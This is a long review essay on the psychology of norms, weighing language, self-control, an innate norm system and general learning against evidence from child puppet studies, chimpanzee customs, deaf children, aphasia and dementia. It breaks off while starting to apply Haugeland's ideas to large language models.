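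### A system dedicated to norms

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), Sripada and Stich propose that people are born with a mental system for norms. An acquisition mechanism learns the local norms, and an implementation mechanism puts them to use.

1. Nadia sees her relatives stop at the door to take off their shoes, and hears her grandmother call someone back. The acquisition mechanism registers these as cues that there is a norm.
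2. It infers what the norm requires, such as "no shoes in this house".
3. The norm goes into a database in the implementation mechanism.
4. One arrow runs from the database to a motivation to comply. Nadia wants to take her shoes off as an end in itself, even when the hall is empty.
5. Another arrow runs to a motivation to punish, by way of the emotions. When her uncle keeps his boots on, Nadia detects the violation, gets angry and wants to tell him off.

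The evidence that emotions drive punishment is better than the evidence that they drive compliance. In one study, low doses of sulpiride, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, reduced people's anger and their willingness to punish unfairness. Sripada and Stich suspect that emotions also drive compliance but found no persuasive evidence for it.

Language's role in this system is mostly to provide cues. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of children's misbehaviour in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and found that the children often heard the rules stated. But people may not store norms as sentences. Sripada and Stich think people might instead remember clear examples, such as someone stealing from a church collection plate, and condemn new actions that resemble them.

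Sripada and Stich also suspect that people keep "two sets of books", storing the moral beliefs they can state and argue about separately from the norm database. Nadia might decide as an adult that shoes indoors are harmless and still wince at her uncle's boots. They admit there is little evidence for this, but it would explain why arguments often change what people say about a norm more than how they react when someone breaks it.

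The model explains the appetite for norms more directly than language or florid control does. The acquisition mechanism runs automatically, and people can't switch it off, though it may wind down some time after adolescence. Nadia takes up the rule about shoes because she has a system that takes up rules, whether or not they are useful. The model also explains censoriousness, which florid control doesn't. Sripada and Stich point out that children who learn that hitting babies is wrong get angry at people who do it, though hardly anyone teaches them to get angry.

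Sripada and Stich call the idea that children absorb every norm around them, and no others, the "Pac-Man thesis", after the video game character that eats whatever it gets close to. They doubt it is quite true. The philosopher Shaun Nichols compared sixteenth-century etiquette manuals from northern Europe with modern manners and found that rules against disgusting acts were more likely to survive than other rules. So people may pick up or remember some norms more easily than others.

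However, nothing in the boxes makes a new norm. The system might create one by mistake, for example if Nadia sees her grandmother put the blue cup on the top shelf twice and concludes that it has to go there. That wouldn't explain children who knowingly invent a rule about cracks in the pavement.

### Learning without a norm system

Heyes thinks the facts behind this model don't show that anyone is born with a system for norms. All societies have norms, but they also face similar problems of cooperation, and people with ordinary powers of learning might have solved them in roughly similar ways. The importance of norms isn't good evidence either, because reading is also important and is too recent for humans to have evolved a system for it. Children follow norms early, but that is evidence of an innate system only if they haven't yet had the chance to learn them. They may have had many chances,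 because adults constantly reveal their attitudes through tone of voice and remarks about other people.

Heyes therefore starts from three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What it consists of | Whether it needs words |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Doing what the group approves of and avoiding what it forbids | No |
| Enforcement | Reacting well to approved behaviour and badly to forbidden behaviour | No |
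| Commentary | Saying what people ought or ought not to do | Yes |

Compliance begins with reward. Heyes's example is a child in Victorian England who learns to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first she does it for smiles and attention. After enough repetitions, it may become a habit that is hard to stop. Or she may come to enjoy standing up for its own sake, because the feeling of doing it has so often come with a reward.

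Enforcement can even begin without anyone intending it. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and to find unexpected events unpleasant. Someone who sees unusual behaviour therefore feels slightly worse and is less friendly to the person responsible, which discourages the behaviour. Children also learn which reactions work. On Heyes's account, a toddler who says "must" may have learned only that it is a "pushy word", one that gets other people to change what they are doing.

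This is close to Haugeland's conformism. But Haugeland assumed his creatures were built to conform, whereas Heyes traces both imitation and censure to learning processes that animals also use to choose food or acquire skills.

Commentary involves what Heyes calls explicit normativity, the ability to think about what others expect and what is allowed. She argues that children build this ability from reasoning and their understanding of other minds, largely through conversation. She calls it a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that people inherit through culture, like literacy. Once children have it, they can use it to regulate their habits and first reactions.

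So Clark would be right about commentary and Haugeland about compliance and enforcement. Self-control would matter mainly when people deliberately override a habit.

Heyes can also explain why people keep useless norms. The learning processes respond to how common an act is and how well it has recently turned out, not to whether it benefits anyone in the long run. In her view, genetic evolution gave humans better memories, more interest in faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards, but no special hunger for norms. If she is right, norm-hungriness begins largely as a desire for approval.

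A dislike of the unfamiliar explains some enforcement poorly. For example, people scold those who litter in a car park full of litter, even though littering is the most familiar behaviour there. Heyes can attribute this to explicit rules or to past rewards for objecting, but then a dislike of the unfamiliar explains only how enforcement gets started.

### The charge that rules come back in

Heyes focused on behaviour because she thought it unclear what a rule in the head would be. Treating it as a sentence would assume that norms depend on something like language before anyone had investigated whether they do. If it isn't a sentence, it is hard to say how it differs from any other mental state.

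Westra and Andrews (2023) agree with Heyes's criticism but argue that her alternative has the same problem. Taking off one's shoes counts as compliance, and telling someone off counts as enforcement, only because there is a rule. They conclude that Heyes removed rules from the definition of norms but still relies on them to define normative behaviour.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, a reply to commentaries, Heyes (2022) defines compliance and enforcement by their effects on each other. Compliance is behaviour that the group's reactions sustain, and enforcement is behaviour that sustains other people's compliance by rewarding or punishing them. If Nadia stays in her socks because relatives frown at shoes, she is complying and they are enforcing, and an observer can establish this without finding a rule in anyone's head.

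The reply answers the charge, but Heyes's definition may be too broad. Suppose a boy hits anyone who takes his favourite seat on the school bus, until nobody else sits there. On Heyes's definition, his hitting seems to count as enforcement and the other children's avoidance as compliance, but on Haugeland's he is no more upholding a norm than a dominant animal guarding its food.

Westra and Andrews prefer to start from "normative regularities", the patterns of conformity that a community maintains. They treat "rule" as a convenient description of such a pattern, which leaves open how people's minds produce it. Their definition may also cover the bus example, depending on whether one boy's blows count as the community maintaining the pattern.

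The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Heyes also thinks that norms belong to groups, and she warns against using "rule" both for a group's practice and for what is in its members' heads, because this makes it look as if what is in their heads fully explains the practice. She compares that explanation to explaining a group's size by its members' beliefs about it. Those beliefs may have some effect, since people might leave a group they thought was too small, but they are far from a full explanation.

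### Is there something between the two?

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) also criticize Heyes's account. Like her, they reject an innate norm system, but they think young children do more than track what is common and what gets rewarded. In their view, ordinary abilities to understand intentions and share goals already give toddlers some sense that an action can be correct or mistaken. They cite studies in which toddlers' objections depended on factors such as whether the players had agreed to a game's rules, and note that many of these studies controlled for how familiar the actions were.

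Heyes replied that researchers in this tradition mostly look for results that fit their own theory, and rarely run experiments where a specific rival theory predicts a different result. Her criticism is fair, but it also applies to her own account, because she has shown that familiarity and reward could produce toddlers' protests but hasn't shown that they do.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny questioned the other half of Heyes's account. He suggested that people may think about norms the same way they think about everything else, so only the subject matter is special. Heyes conceded that he might be right. She relies partly on a comparison with literacy, which also takes effort to learn, becomes automatic with practice and is much harder for some people than for others.

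If thinking about norms is so useful, natural selection might eventually have made it innate, even if people originally had to learn it. Heyes answers this objection with evidence about fear. Snakes attract people's attention more than flowers do, but once people have learned to fear something, the fear fades at the same rate for both. She infers that evolution changed what people notice, not how they learn. This makes it plausible that people still have to learn to think about norms, though norms could have been an exception.

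### Different norms, different mechanisms

Westra and Andrews question the assumption, which they find in most of these theories, that a single kind of process underlies every social norm. They call the supposed capacity "ought-thought" and observe that researchers disagree about what it is. Some identify it with representing rules, some with wanting to comply for its own sake, and others with a distinctive feeling or shared goals.

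The disagreement matters because an experiment that convinces one side won't convince the other. For example, evidence that an animal punishes others out of anger won't persuade someone who thinks norms require represented rules.

Their alternative, normative pluralism, is that the mechanisms differ from norm to norm and from person to person, and include features of people's surroundings. For example, Ana may queue at the post office out of habit, Ben because he dreads a scene, and Chloe because she thinks it unfair to push in. A rope barrier also guides all three into a line. Queuing is a norm there even if the three customers' minds have little in common.

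Pluralists can use both language and florid control to explain norms. A vow of chastity might depend on both, while the distance people keep in conversation might depend on neither. But pluralism makes the strength of norm-hungriness more puzzling, because it isn't obvious why so many separate mechanisms would all support norms in one species. A possible answer is that communities use whatever methods work. If fear doesn't make people comply, praise or physical restraint might. The norms people observe today would then be the ones that some method succeeded in maintaining.

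### Is the motivation to keep norms basic?

Even if people keep norms for their own sake, their desire to do so may come from other motives. A man may start running to lose weight and end up running because he loves it. His motivation is then intrinsic, meaning that he runs for the sake of running, but it isn't basic, because it grew out of his desire to lose weight.

In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, Kelly distinguishes internalized norms, which people are intrinsically motivated to keep, from incentivized ones. A driver who loves speed may stay below 55 miles per hour only to avoid a ticket. If the limit rises to 80, or she knows there are no police on the road, she speeds up. Someone who has internalized a norm is less sensitive to such changes.

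There is good evidence that some motivation to enforce norms is intrinsic. Sripada and Stich describe an experiment in which the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 people into anonymous groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money to keep or invest. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so investing a unit cost the player 0.6 units but left the group as a whole 0.6 units better off. If everyone invested everything, each player ended with 32 units, but a player who kept all his money while the other three invested all of theirs ended with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

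Players could then pay one unit to make another player lose three. The groups changed after every round, so a punisher couldn't expect to profit from the other person's better behaviour or to build a reputation. Yet 84.3% of players punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

Heyes accepts that people are intrinsically motivated to punish, but thinks that such games exaggerate the strength of this motive, because players may want to impress the experimenter, who is always watching. Outside the laboratory, people in Western countries seldom sacrifice anything to punish wrongs done to strangers when nobody is looking. She also doubts that the motive is specific to norms, since laboratory rats and mice will work for the chance to fight.

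Kelly sets out four views of where intrinsic motivation to keep norms comes from.

- It comes from basic emotions such as anger, shame or disgust, which the mind attaches to particular rules. Fear would fit here too.
- It comes from a wider range of sources, including desires and the urge to imitate, and the source for keeping a norm may differ from the source for enforcing it.
- It comes from simple good and bad feelings, out of which people also construct their emotions.
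- It is basic, and the norm system can attach it to a rule without borrowing from anything else.

Behavior in anonymous games can't show which of these views is right. Someone who punishes a stranger at her own expense may be acting from a basic motive, from anger, or from a habit acquired when punishing benefited her. Concern for reputation could also leave a habit, since a person who has spent her life among people who might find out what she did could go on behaving well when nobody can find out.

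Introspection doesn't settle it either. In *Affect is at the heart of norm psychology*, Birch (2023) objected that Heyes had neglected the felt pressure to follow norms. Heyes agreed that she had said too little about it, but when she considered his example, she noticed no special feeling of obligation, only a general conflict, like being in a hurry and unable to decide whether to switch supermarket queues.

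Kelly suggests that finding the same motivation in many other animals would support the fourth view, because it would suggest that the motivation is old and fundamental. But the motivation might have evolved recently, and only in humans. Researchers would then have to rule out every other source, and they could never be sure that their list was complete. Kelly takes no side. For now the derived views seem preferable, because anger, habit and concern for reputation certainly exist and can explain much of the same behaviour.

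Intrinsic motivation complicates the case for florid control, whatever its source. Kelly thinks internalized norms move people directly, without deliberation, so people often have to restrain themselves to *break* one. The confederates Milgram asked to jump queues seem to have had to do this. Florid control is more plausible for what Kelly calls avowed norms, which people choose and impose on themselves, such as a resolution to write in a journal for half an hour every day. He thinks these probably depend on quite different mental processes from internalized ones.

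### What would count against each account

Heyes proposes a test that could count against either her account or Sripada and Stich's. Children who watch an adult use an object often protest when a puppet then uses it differently. Researchers could first reward the children for doing the opposite of what adults do. If protest comes from general learning, those children should start protesting when the puppet copies the adult. If it comes from a system built to find norms, the rewards should make little difference.

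A reversal would therefore count against Sripada and Stich, as would finding that children pick up norms no more readily than other regularities, or that they punish only where someone has shown them how. A community in which many healthy people never acquired the local norms would be even harder to explain, but Sripada and Stich know of no such community.

Heyes's account would be hard to defend if the children kept protesting as before. Her claim about commentary can be tested differently. If children could reason about what is forbidden before hearing enough talk about it to learn how, this way of thinking would probably not come from culture. Evidence that it develops on the same schedule no matter how much adults discuss norms with children would also suggest this.

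Pluralism is the hardest of the three to refute, because it allows for almost any mixture of mechanisms. The clearest evidence against Westra and Andrews would be a single process at work in very different norms. For example, an injury might disrupt a person's table manners, queuing and sense of fairness while leaving her habits, fears and concern for her reputation intact. Without such evidence, pluralists can accommodate most results unless they say in advance which norms depend on which mechanisms. They might predict that someone who lost her language would still stand at the customary distance from strangers but would struggle to keep a newly made vow.

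## Evidence from children, other animals and people without full language

Children learn to talk, to control themselves and to follow norms during the same few years, so watching them grow up doesn't show which ability depends on which. Researchers have tried to separate the three by testing very young children, and by studying animals that don't talk and people who learned language late or lost it.

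### Correcting a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, introduced 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds to a puppet called Max. While Max was away, an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter, and called this "daxing". She also got the block into the gutter by tipping the board, but treated that as a mistake. After the child took a turn, Max came back, said he was going to dax, and tipped the board.

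The three-year-olds often told Max that this was wrong. They rarely did so in a control version, where the adult had presented both ways of moving the block as equally good and Max had said only that he would show the child something. So they weren't objecting just because they liked the bat. The two-year-olds also objected more when Max had made a mistake, but mainly by giving him orders, such as to take the stick.

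A second experiment varied only what Max announced. Another 24 three-year-olds built with blocks and then learned a game with the same blocks. Max came in and started building. The children protested if he had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. A further 24 two-year-olds showed the same pattern with a simpler game, though again they gave orders rather than using words like "wrong".

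The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that norms usually hold only in certain contexts. The second experiment is good evidence that three-year-olds understand this, because they only objected to building when Max was supposed to be daxing.

It is less clear that the children thought Max had fallen short of a standard. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, offer other explanations and conclude that protest alone doesn't show that a child understands norms. For example, the children may have minded that Max's actions didn't match his words. He said he would dax and then did something else, and a child might object in the same way if he said he would fetch a ball and then sat down.

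*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* raises a different objection, that the rules defining a game aren't social norms, so experiments with games reveal little about how children come to understand such norms. The rules of daxing do resemble those of chess more than they resemble table manners, because someone who tips the board isn't daxing.

The children who stayed silent are also hard to interpret. Those who had corrected Max's simpler mistakes during a warm-up were more likely to protest later, with a correlation of 0.46. Some of the others may have noticed his mistake but been too shy to mention it.

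All these children could talk, and the adult gave the game a name, so the results fit any of the claims about language. They offer little support for florid control, because telling off a puppet requires no restraint.

### A norm from a single action

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that three-year-olds infer norms from new actions even when no adult uses words such as "right" or "should". In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) then tried to remove every sign that there was a norm to learn.

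In one of the two experiments, an adult found some junk on the child's chair and put it in a rubbish bag. Later, a woman rummaged in the bag, pulled out a piece of bark and a hooked branch, laughed at them, and used the branch to drag the bark towards her. Max then dragged the bark with the branch in a different position. The result was much the same, so there was no practical reason to object.

The 48 three-year-olds were in three equal groups. One group saw the woman demonstrate the action to them. Another saw a stranger at a nearby table do it deliberately, and the third saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!". The other experiment used the same three conditions with another 48 children, but the objects came from the woman's own bag and included proper tools.

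| Where the objects came from | Demonstrated to the child | Done deliberately by a stranger | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| A rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The figures are the average number of trials, out of four, in which a child protested. In both experiments the children protested more after deliberate actions than after accidents, and it made no clear difference whether anyone had been teaching them. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", meaning they see norms where there aren't any.

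This is probably the best evidence that children look for norms rather than merely absorbing the ones adults press on them. But with the junk, children protested in fewer than a quarter of trials even after a demonstration. The researchers also counted some mild reactions as protest, such as showing Max the original action or telling the adult that Max was doing it differently, though a child can notice a difference without thinking it is wrong.

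The results don't rule out Heyes's account either, on which children learn norms through reward and familiarity. The children had a turn with the objects before Max did. If they copied deliberate actions more often than accidental ones, the deliberate actions would have become more familiar to them, and perhaps more enjoyable.

The result counts against the idea that children need to hear a rule to adopt it. But it doesn't show that a child without language would do the same, since these children had already spent years hearing adults say what they must and mustn't do.

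### Norms that children invent

Conformism has trouble explaining why people make new norms. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy. A new puppet then played with it the "wrong" way. Five-year-olds who had invented their way of playing and played entirely alone protested about as often as those who had invented it with others. The three-year-olds protested too, though less often. Neither age group seemed to care whether an adult had asked for a game with rules or just a way to play.

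A child who has invented a way to play by herself has no group to conform to, so conformism alone does not seem to explain her protest. She may have been protecting her own invention, as she might protect a tower of bricks. The study shows how readily children turn an invention into a rule for everyone, but because the adults had asked them to invent something, it does not show that they would have done so unprompted.

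Michael Tomasello co-wrote all four of these studies. It would be useful for independent laboratories to repeat them, particularly the experiments with junk, where each group had only 16 children.

### Infants

Infants could tell us more than three-year-olds about whether norms come before language, but the evidence about them is much weaker. Kristin Andrews, in *Naïve normativity*, proposes that infants have a sense of how "we" do things long before they can state a rule. She compares this to the way goslings that hatched in front of the zoologist Konrad Lorenz followed him around as if they belonged with him. She also thinks it could explain why infants in experiments preferred a puppet that helped another puppet to one that got in its way.

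When ManyBabies, a collaboration of many laboratories, tried to reproduce infants' preference for helpers, only about half the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. According to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates*, some earlier attempts had succeeded, and ManyBabies used videos where the original experimenters had used live puppets. It is still unclear whether infants have this preference. But even a reliable preference wouldn't show that they grasp norms, since they might simply like whoever is nice.

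### Copying useless steps

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to use a stick to get a reward out of a box. The first few steps did nothing. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied those steps along with the useful ones. When it was transparent, they could see that the steps did nothing, and mostly left them out. The children copied them with both boxes.

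Zanna Clay and Claudio Tennie found an even sharper difference between children and bonobos. A person made pointless gestures over a small box before opening it. Many of the 77 children, aged three to five, repeated the gestures, but none of the 46 bonobos did. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because only the children were watching a member of their own species.

Stefanie Keupp and her colleagues found that children copied useless steps and also objected when a puppet left them out, especially if an adult had presented the whole sequence as an activity with its own name. This looks more like following a norm than mistakenly assuming that the steps must do something.

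Some children copy less faithfully. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett gave a similar task to Aka hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic. The children copied few of the useless steps, and fewer than the adults did. If such copying came from an evolved system that matured early everywhere, we would expect the children to have copied more. Upbringing seems to matter a good deal, as Heyes would predict.

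None of this suggests that florid control separates the children from the apes, because waving a hand over a box takes very little self-control. Language could still be part of the explanation, since the children could talk and the apes couldn't.

### Grass in the ear

Apes sometimes copy things that have no evident use. In 2010, a chimpanzee called Julie at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia kept putting a stiff blade of grass in her ear and leaving it there while she groomed or rested. Van Leeuwen, Cronin and Haun (2014), in *A group-specific arbitrary tradition in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, analysed 740 hours of video recorded over a year from Julie's group and three others. Eight of the 12 chimpanzees in her group, including Julie, wore grass in their ears. The cameras recorded the behaviour only once among the 82 chimpanzees in the other groups.

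Julie wore grass 168 times, and the other seven did so 65 times between them. In 61 of those 65 cases, Julie was wearing grass too. Most of the others may have been responding to the sight of her, much as one person's yawn sets off another's, rather than adopting a habit of their own. But two of them still wore grass after she died in 2013, and never at the same time as each other.

van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics*, describe a second outbreak in a different group at the sanctuary. In August 2023 a male called Juma put grass in his ear, and within a week four others out of the group's eight members had done so. He then started wearing grass in his rectum, and five others eventually took that up. During about 1,100 hours of observation, the researchers saw only two of the 136 chimpanzees in other groups wear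 grass in their ears, both in Julie's old group. None wore it in the rectum.

A statistical analysis strongly favoured social learning over independent invention. It treated each chimpanzee as equally connected to everyone in its own group and to nobody outside it, so it is good evidence that the habits spread within the group but doesn't show who copied whom. Neither the researchers nor the vets saw signs of infection or discomfort, which makes it less likely that the chimpanzees were relieving an itch. According to Live Science's *Chimps develop fashion trend by shoving grass in their ears*, the two groups had no contact but shared human keepers, who may have been the source of the ear habit.

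These chimpanzees had no language and apparently no biological reason to wear grass, so an arbitrary custom can spread without words. It can probably also spread without florid control, since wearing grass doesn't seem to require it.

But a custom isn't necessarily a norm, and the chimpanzees were imitative but not censorious by Haugeland's definition. Neither study reports that any chimpanzee corrected another for going without grass, or removed grass that another wore the wrong way. At least one longstanding member of Juma's group, Miriam, never joined in either fashion.

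Approval might have played a part. In Utrecht University's *A pointless fashion trend*, van Leeuwen suggests that copying another chimpanzee might strengthen bonds by showing the other that it has been noticed. Of three newcomers who joined Juma's group in December 2023, the one with the closest ties to the others was the only one to start wearing grass. If copying does strengthen bonds, van Leeuwen and colleagues expect chimpanzees that adopt a fashion to gain some benefit, such as more grooming, but researchers haven't yet established that they do.

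According to Durham University's *Chimpanzees adopt social 'fads' even when they serve no purpose, study finds* (2025), nobody has seen a fad like this in wild chimpanzees, perhaps because captive ones have more free time. If so, spare time helps explain useless customs, at least in apes.

### Do other animals enforce norms?

Andrews mentions several ape behaviours that might involve norms, including protests at infanticide, helping others across a road and dismantling poachers' traps. The protests are the most promising example, because an ape that dismantles a trap may only be removing a danger.

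Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and her colleagues showed zoo chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees. The viewers looked much longer at an infanticide than at other scenes, including other violent ones, but they didn't become more agitated. They may have noticed something unusual without disapproving of it. Or they may disapprove of infanticide only in their own group, and films of strangers wouldn't reveal that.

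Katrin Riedl and her colleagues tested punishment more directly, by letting chimpanzees collapse a tray so that a thief lost the food it had stolen. Dominant chimpanzees punished thieves who had stolen from them, but not those who had stolen from another chimpanzee, even a relative. We would expect this from animals that defend their own food and have no norm against theft.

So far, the evidence that apes copy one another is much better than the evidence that they make one another conform. But if chimpanzees don't punish in one experiment, that doesn't prove they never enforce norms, since researchers might miss subtle signs of disapproval.

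### Sweets and numerals

Sarah Boysen and her colleagues gave five chimpanzees a choice between two amounts of sweets. The experimenters took away whichever amount a chimpanzee pointed to and gave it the other, so to get four sweets instead of one, it had to point to the one. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger amount, but all five immediately did better when the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, whose meaning the chimpanzees had already learned.

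The chimpanzees could apply the rule when shown numerals, but not while looking at sweets. This supports the claim that symbols enable a mind to control itself. However, the numerals may have helped simply by removing the temptation. Later experimenters found that some apes and monkeys could learn to choose the smaller amount with the food in full view, so symbols make the task easier but aren't necessary for it.

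Stephanie Carlson and her colleagues found that three-year-olds have the same difficulty. They did badly with treats but better when pictures of a mouse and an elephant stood for the small and large amounts. Three-year-olds also struggle to change rules. Philip Zelazo and his colleagues asked children to sort cards by colour and then by shape. Many three-year-olds kept sorting by colour, even though they could say where the cards belonged in the shape game.

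At about the same age, children correct puppets over the proper way to drag a piece of bark. Although the experimenters tested different children, three-year-olds seem to adopt arbitrary norms and press them on others while their self-control is still poor. This is a problem for florid control as an explanation of how norm-hungriness begins. Colombo could reply that three-year-olds don't yet keep norms that are hard to follow, and that florid control explains how they later manage to.

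The chimpanzees' task doesn't test florid control, because their goal was to get more sweets. A closer test would be whether an animal will give up food for the sake of something useless.

### Deaf children

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and many have little access to either speech or signing in their early years. Nicola Botting and her colleagues compared the language and executive function of 108 deaf and 125 hearing children, aged about eight. Executive function includes abilities such as planning, resisting impulses and holding things in mind, and the tasks used to test it didn't involve speaking.

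The deaf children did worse on those tasks, even after the researchers allowed for nonverbal intelligence and speed. Differences in language could statistically account for much of the gap in executive function, but differences in executive function couldn't account for the gap in language. When members of the same team followed deaf and hearing children over two years, those who began with larger vocabularies made greater gains in executive function, but better executive function at the start didn't predict greater gains in vocabulary.

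Deafness itself doesn't seem to cause trouble with self-control. Matthew Hall and his colleagues studied deaf children who had learned to sign from their deaf parents. According to their parents, these children had no more trouble than hearing children.

This is some of the best evidence for Clark's side of the argument, because it suggests that self-control depends partly on language. If so, language and florid control aren't really rival explanations, and anyone who explains norms by self-control has to explain much of that self-control by language. But a correlation can't establish this, because a lack of shared activity might delay both language and self-control. Parents who can't easily converse with a child also find it harder to teach her to wait, take turns or finish what she has started.

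These studies also measured self-control rather than norms. A deaf child with a small vocabulary might do badly at a planning task and still protest when someone takes her place at the table.

### Blocking inner speech

Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake asked adults to work down a list of numbers, alternately adding and subtracting. Switching between the two slows people down, and it slowed them much more when they had to repeat letters aloud, which makes it hard to talk to oneself. Tapping a foot had no such effect. Repeating letters slowed them less when clearer cues, such as plus and minus signs, showed which operation came next.

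So inner speech seems to help people remember what they are supposed to be doing, and it may help them remember norms too. A guest who keeps telling himself to wait for the host has a reminder that an ape lacks, but seeing the other guests sitting with their forks down reminds him just as well. Most everyday norms come with reminders like this.

People may not need inner speech to switch between tasks, even without reminders. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes but switched between tasks just as well. They may have found other ways to keep track. Experiments that block inner speech by having people repeat letters show what happens when people suddenly lose something they are used to relying on. They are weaker evidence about whether those people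 could have managed without it from the start.

### Severe aphasia

Rosemary Varley and her colleagues studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe trouble with grammar. The men had great difficulty telling a sentence about a man killing a lion from one about a lion killing a man. Yet they knew that 59 minus 13 differs from 13 minus 59, and they could do sums with brackets.

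Arithmetic has standards at least as strict as those of table manners, so these men could still follow intricate rules with very little grammar. This is a difficulty for the view that language constitutes norms, although Sellars could say that the men still had something like an inner language. But the men learned arithmetic while they could talk, so the study doesn't show that a person could acquire the rules without language.

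Unfamiliar rules seem to be harder. Juliana Baldo and her colleagues gave stroke patients a card-sorting test in which they had to work out the rule, which changed without warning. Patients with worse language did worse, though other damage from their strokes might explain this. But healthy people also did worse when they had to repeat a word aloud during the test. These results fit the prediction that people who lose language keep their well-practised norms but struggle to hold a new rule in mind.

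### Fluent language with weak control

People with frontotemporal dementia can lose their self-control while they still talk well. Mario Mendez and his colleagues studied 28 patients, 16 of whom had done things such as stealing, driving dangerously or making unwanted sexual advances. When the researchers questioned them, these patients knew what they had done was wrong but said they hadn't been able to stop themselves.

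Being able to state a norm is therefore not enough to keep it, as Colombo would expect. But the disease also dulls people's emotions, so the patients may have cared less about the norms they were breaking. These norms also all forbid something tempting, so the study doesn't show whether patients with weak control would also break norms that don't, such as the one about which side of the plate the fork goes on.

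The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions research suggesting that people may need self-control to break a promise, which fits Kelly's view of internalized norms.

### The findings and the explanations

The table compares the findings with four explanations: language, florid control, an evolved norm system and general learning. The last two give language and florid control smaller roles.

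| Finding | Language | Florid control | Norm system or general learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds correct a puppet's mistakes in a game | Compatible, since they could talk and the game had a name | Little support | Fits both |
| They infer a norm from one deliberate action | Counts against a need to hear the rule | Little support | Fits a norm system best |
| Children enforce rules they invented alone | Compatible | Could explain caring about an arbitrary rule, but not correcting others | Neither explains it easily |
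| Children copy useless steps that apes omit | Compatible | Little support | Fits both, but Aka children favour learning |
| Chimpanzees copy one another's grass-wearing | Not needed for a custom | Not needed for a custom | Fits general learning |
| Chimpanzees choose the smaller amount more easily with numerals | Supports a role for symbols in self-control | Suggests that control has outside help | Says little |
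| Language accounts for much of deaf children's difficulty with executive function | Supports a role in self-control | Suggests that it isn't independent of language | Says little |
| Blocking inner speech makes it harder to switch tasks | Supports a role when reminders are few | Same as above | Says little |
| People with severe aphasia can do arithmetic | Counts against language as constituting norms | Compatible | Compatible |
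| Some patients with dementia know a norm but can't keep it | Not sufficient for keeping norms | Supports it for tempting cases | Compatible |

The evidence from children supports language more than florid control, though largely because every child in those experiments could talk. The best support for florid control comes from adults facing temptation. Neither language nor florid control explains why a three-year-old would care how a puppet drags a piece of bark.

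None of these studies measured language, self-control and readiness to adopt arbitrary norms in the same individuals. Deaf children who are only now learning to sign would be a good group to start with. Researchers could give them a wordless version of the puppet experiment, test how well they resist temptation, and repeat both tests as their signing improves. It would count strongly against Clark's account if the children corrected Max before they could sign much, and against Colombo's if their protests increased with their signing, regardless of their self-control.

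Fluent children with poor self-control would provide a useful contrast. They might correct Max as often as other children do, but break the same rule when alone with something tempting. If so, self-control would matter for keeping norms but not for taking them up or enforcing them.

Strong self-control without symbols is harder to find. An ape that had learned to wait a long time for food, but had never worked with numerals or tokens, would be close to such a case. Researchers could test whether it kept up an arbitrary custom when doing so meant losing food and no other ape was watching. They might try this in Juma's group by offering a chimpanzee a grape that it can reach only by taking the grass out of its ear.

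## What the accounts imply for artificial agents

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent language but have never been hungry, had parents or shared a meal. No person or animal has this combination of traits. If norms depend mainly on language, these models should already have most of what they need to make and keep norms. Haugeland gave a reason to doubt this in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), where he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

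### The rat in the trouser leg

Haugeland was thinking of programs that read and translate ordinary English. One sentence they could not handle was "The box was in the pen", which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed as a test in 1960. Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss why it is hard. A human translator picks the word for a playpen, because a typical box won't fit inside a fountain pen. But if the previous sentence is about a missing microfilm, the box might be tiny enough to fit. A program could store the size of every kind of box and pen and still be unable to identify size as the relevant fact.

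*Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin 2025) sets out four ways in which, on Haugeland's view, making sense of a part requires a larger whole. First, a chess move makes sense only in light of the earlier moves. Second, working out which of two things "was still wet", a raincoat or a bathtub, takes common sense about raincoats. Third, a story can require a grasp of the whole situation. In one that Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* repeats from Haugeland, a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook snags on a rock, then comes loose so suddenly that he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Fourth, the reader has to care about who she is.

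Haugeland illustrated this with a friend who kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she couldn't move without the risk of crushing it. Very sheepishly, she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", suggesting variously that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was.

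His argument can be put in five steps.

1. To understand a text, a reader has to understand what it is about.
2. Many ordinary texts are about things like embarrassment, guilt and pride.
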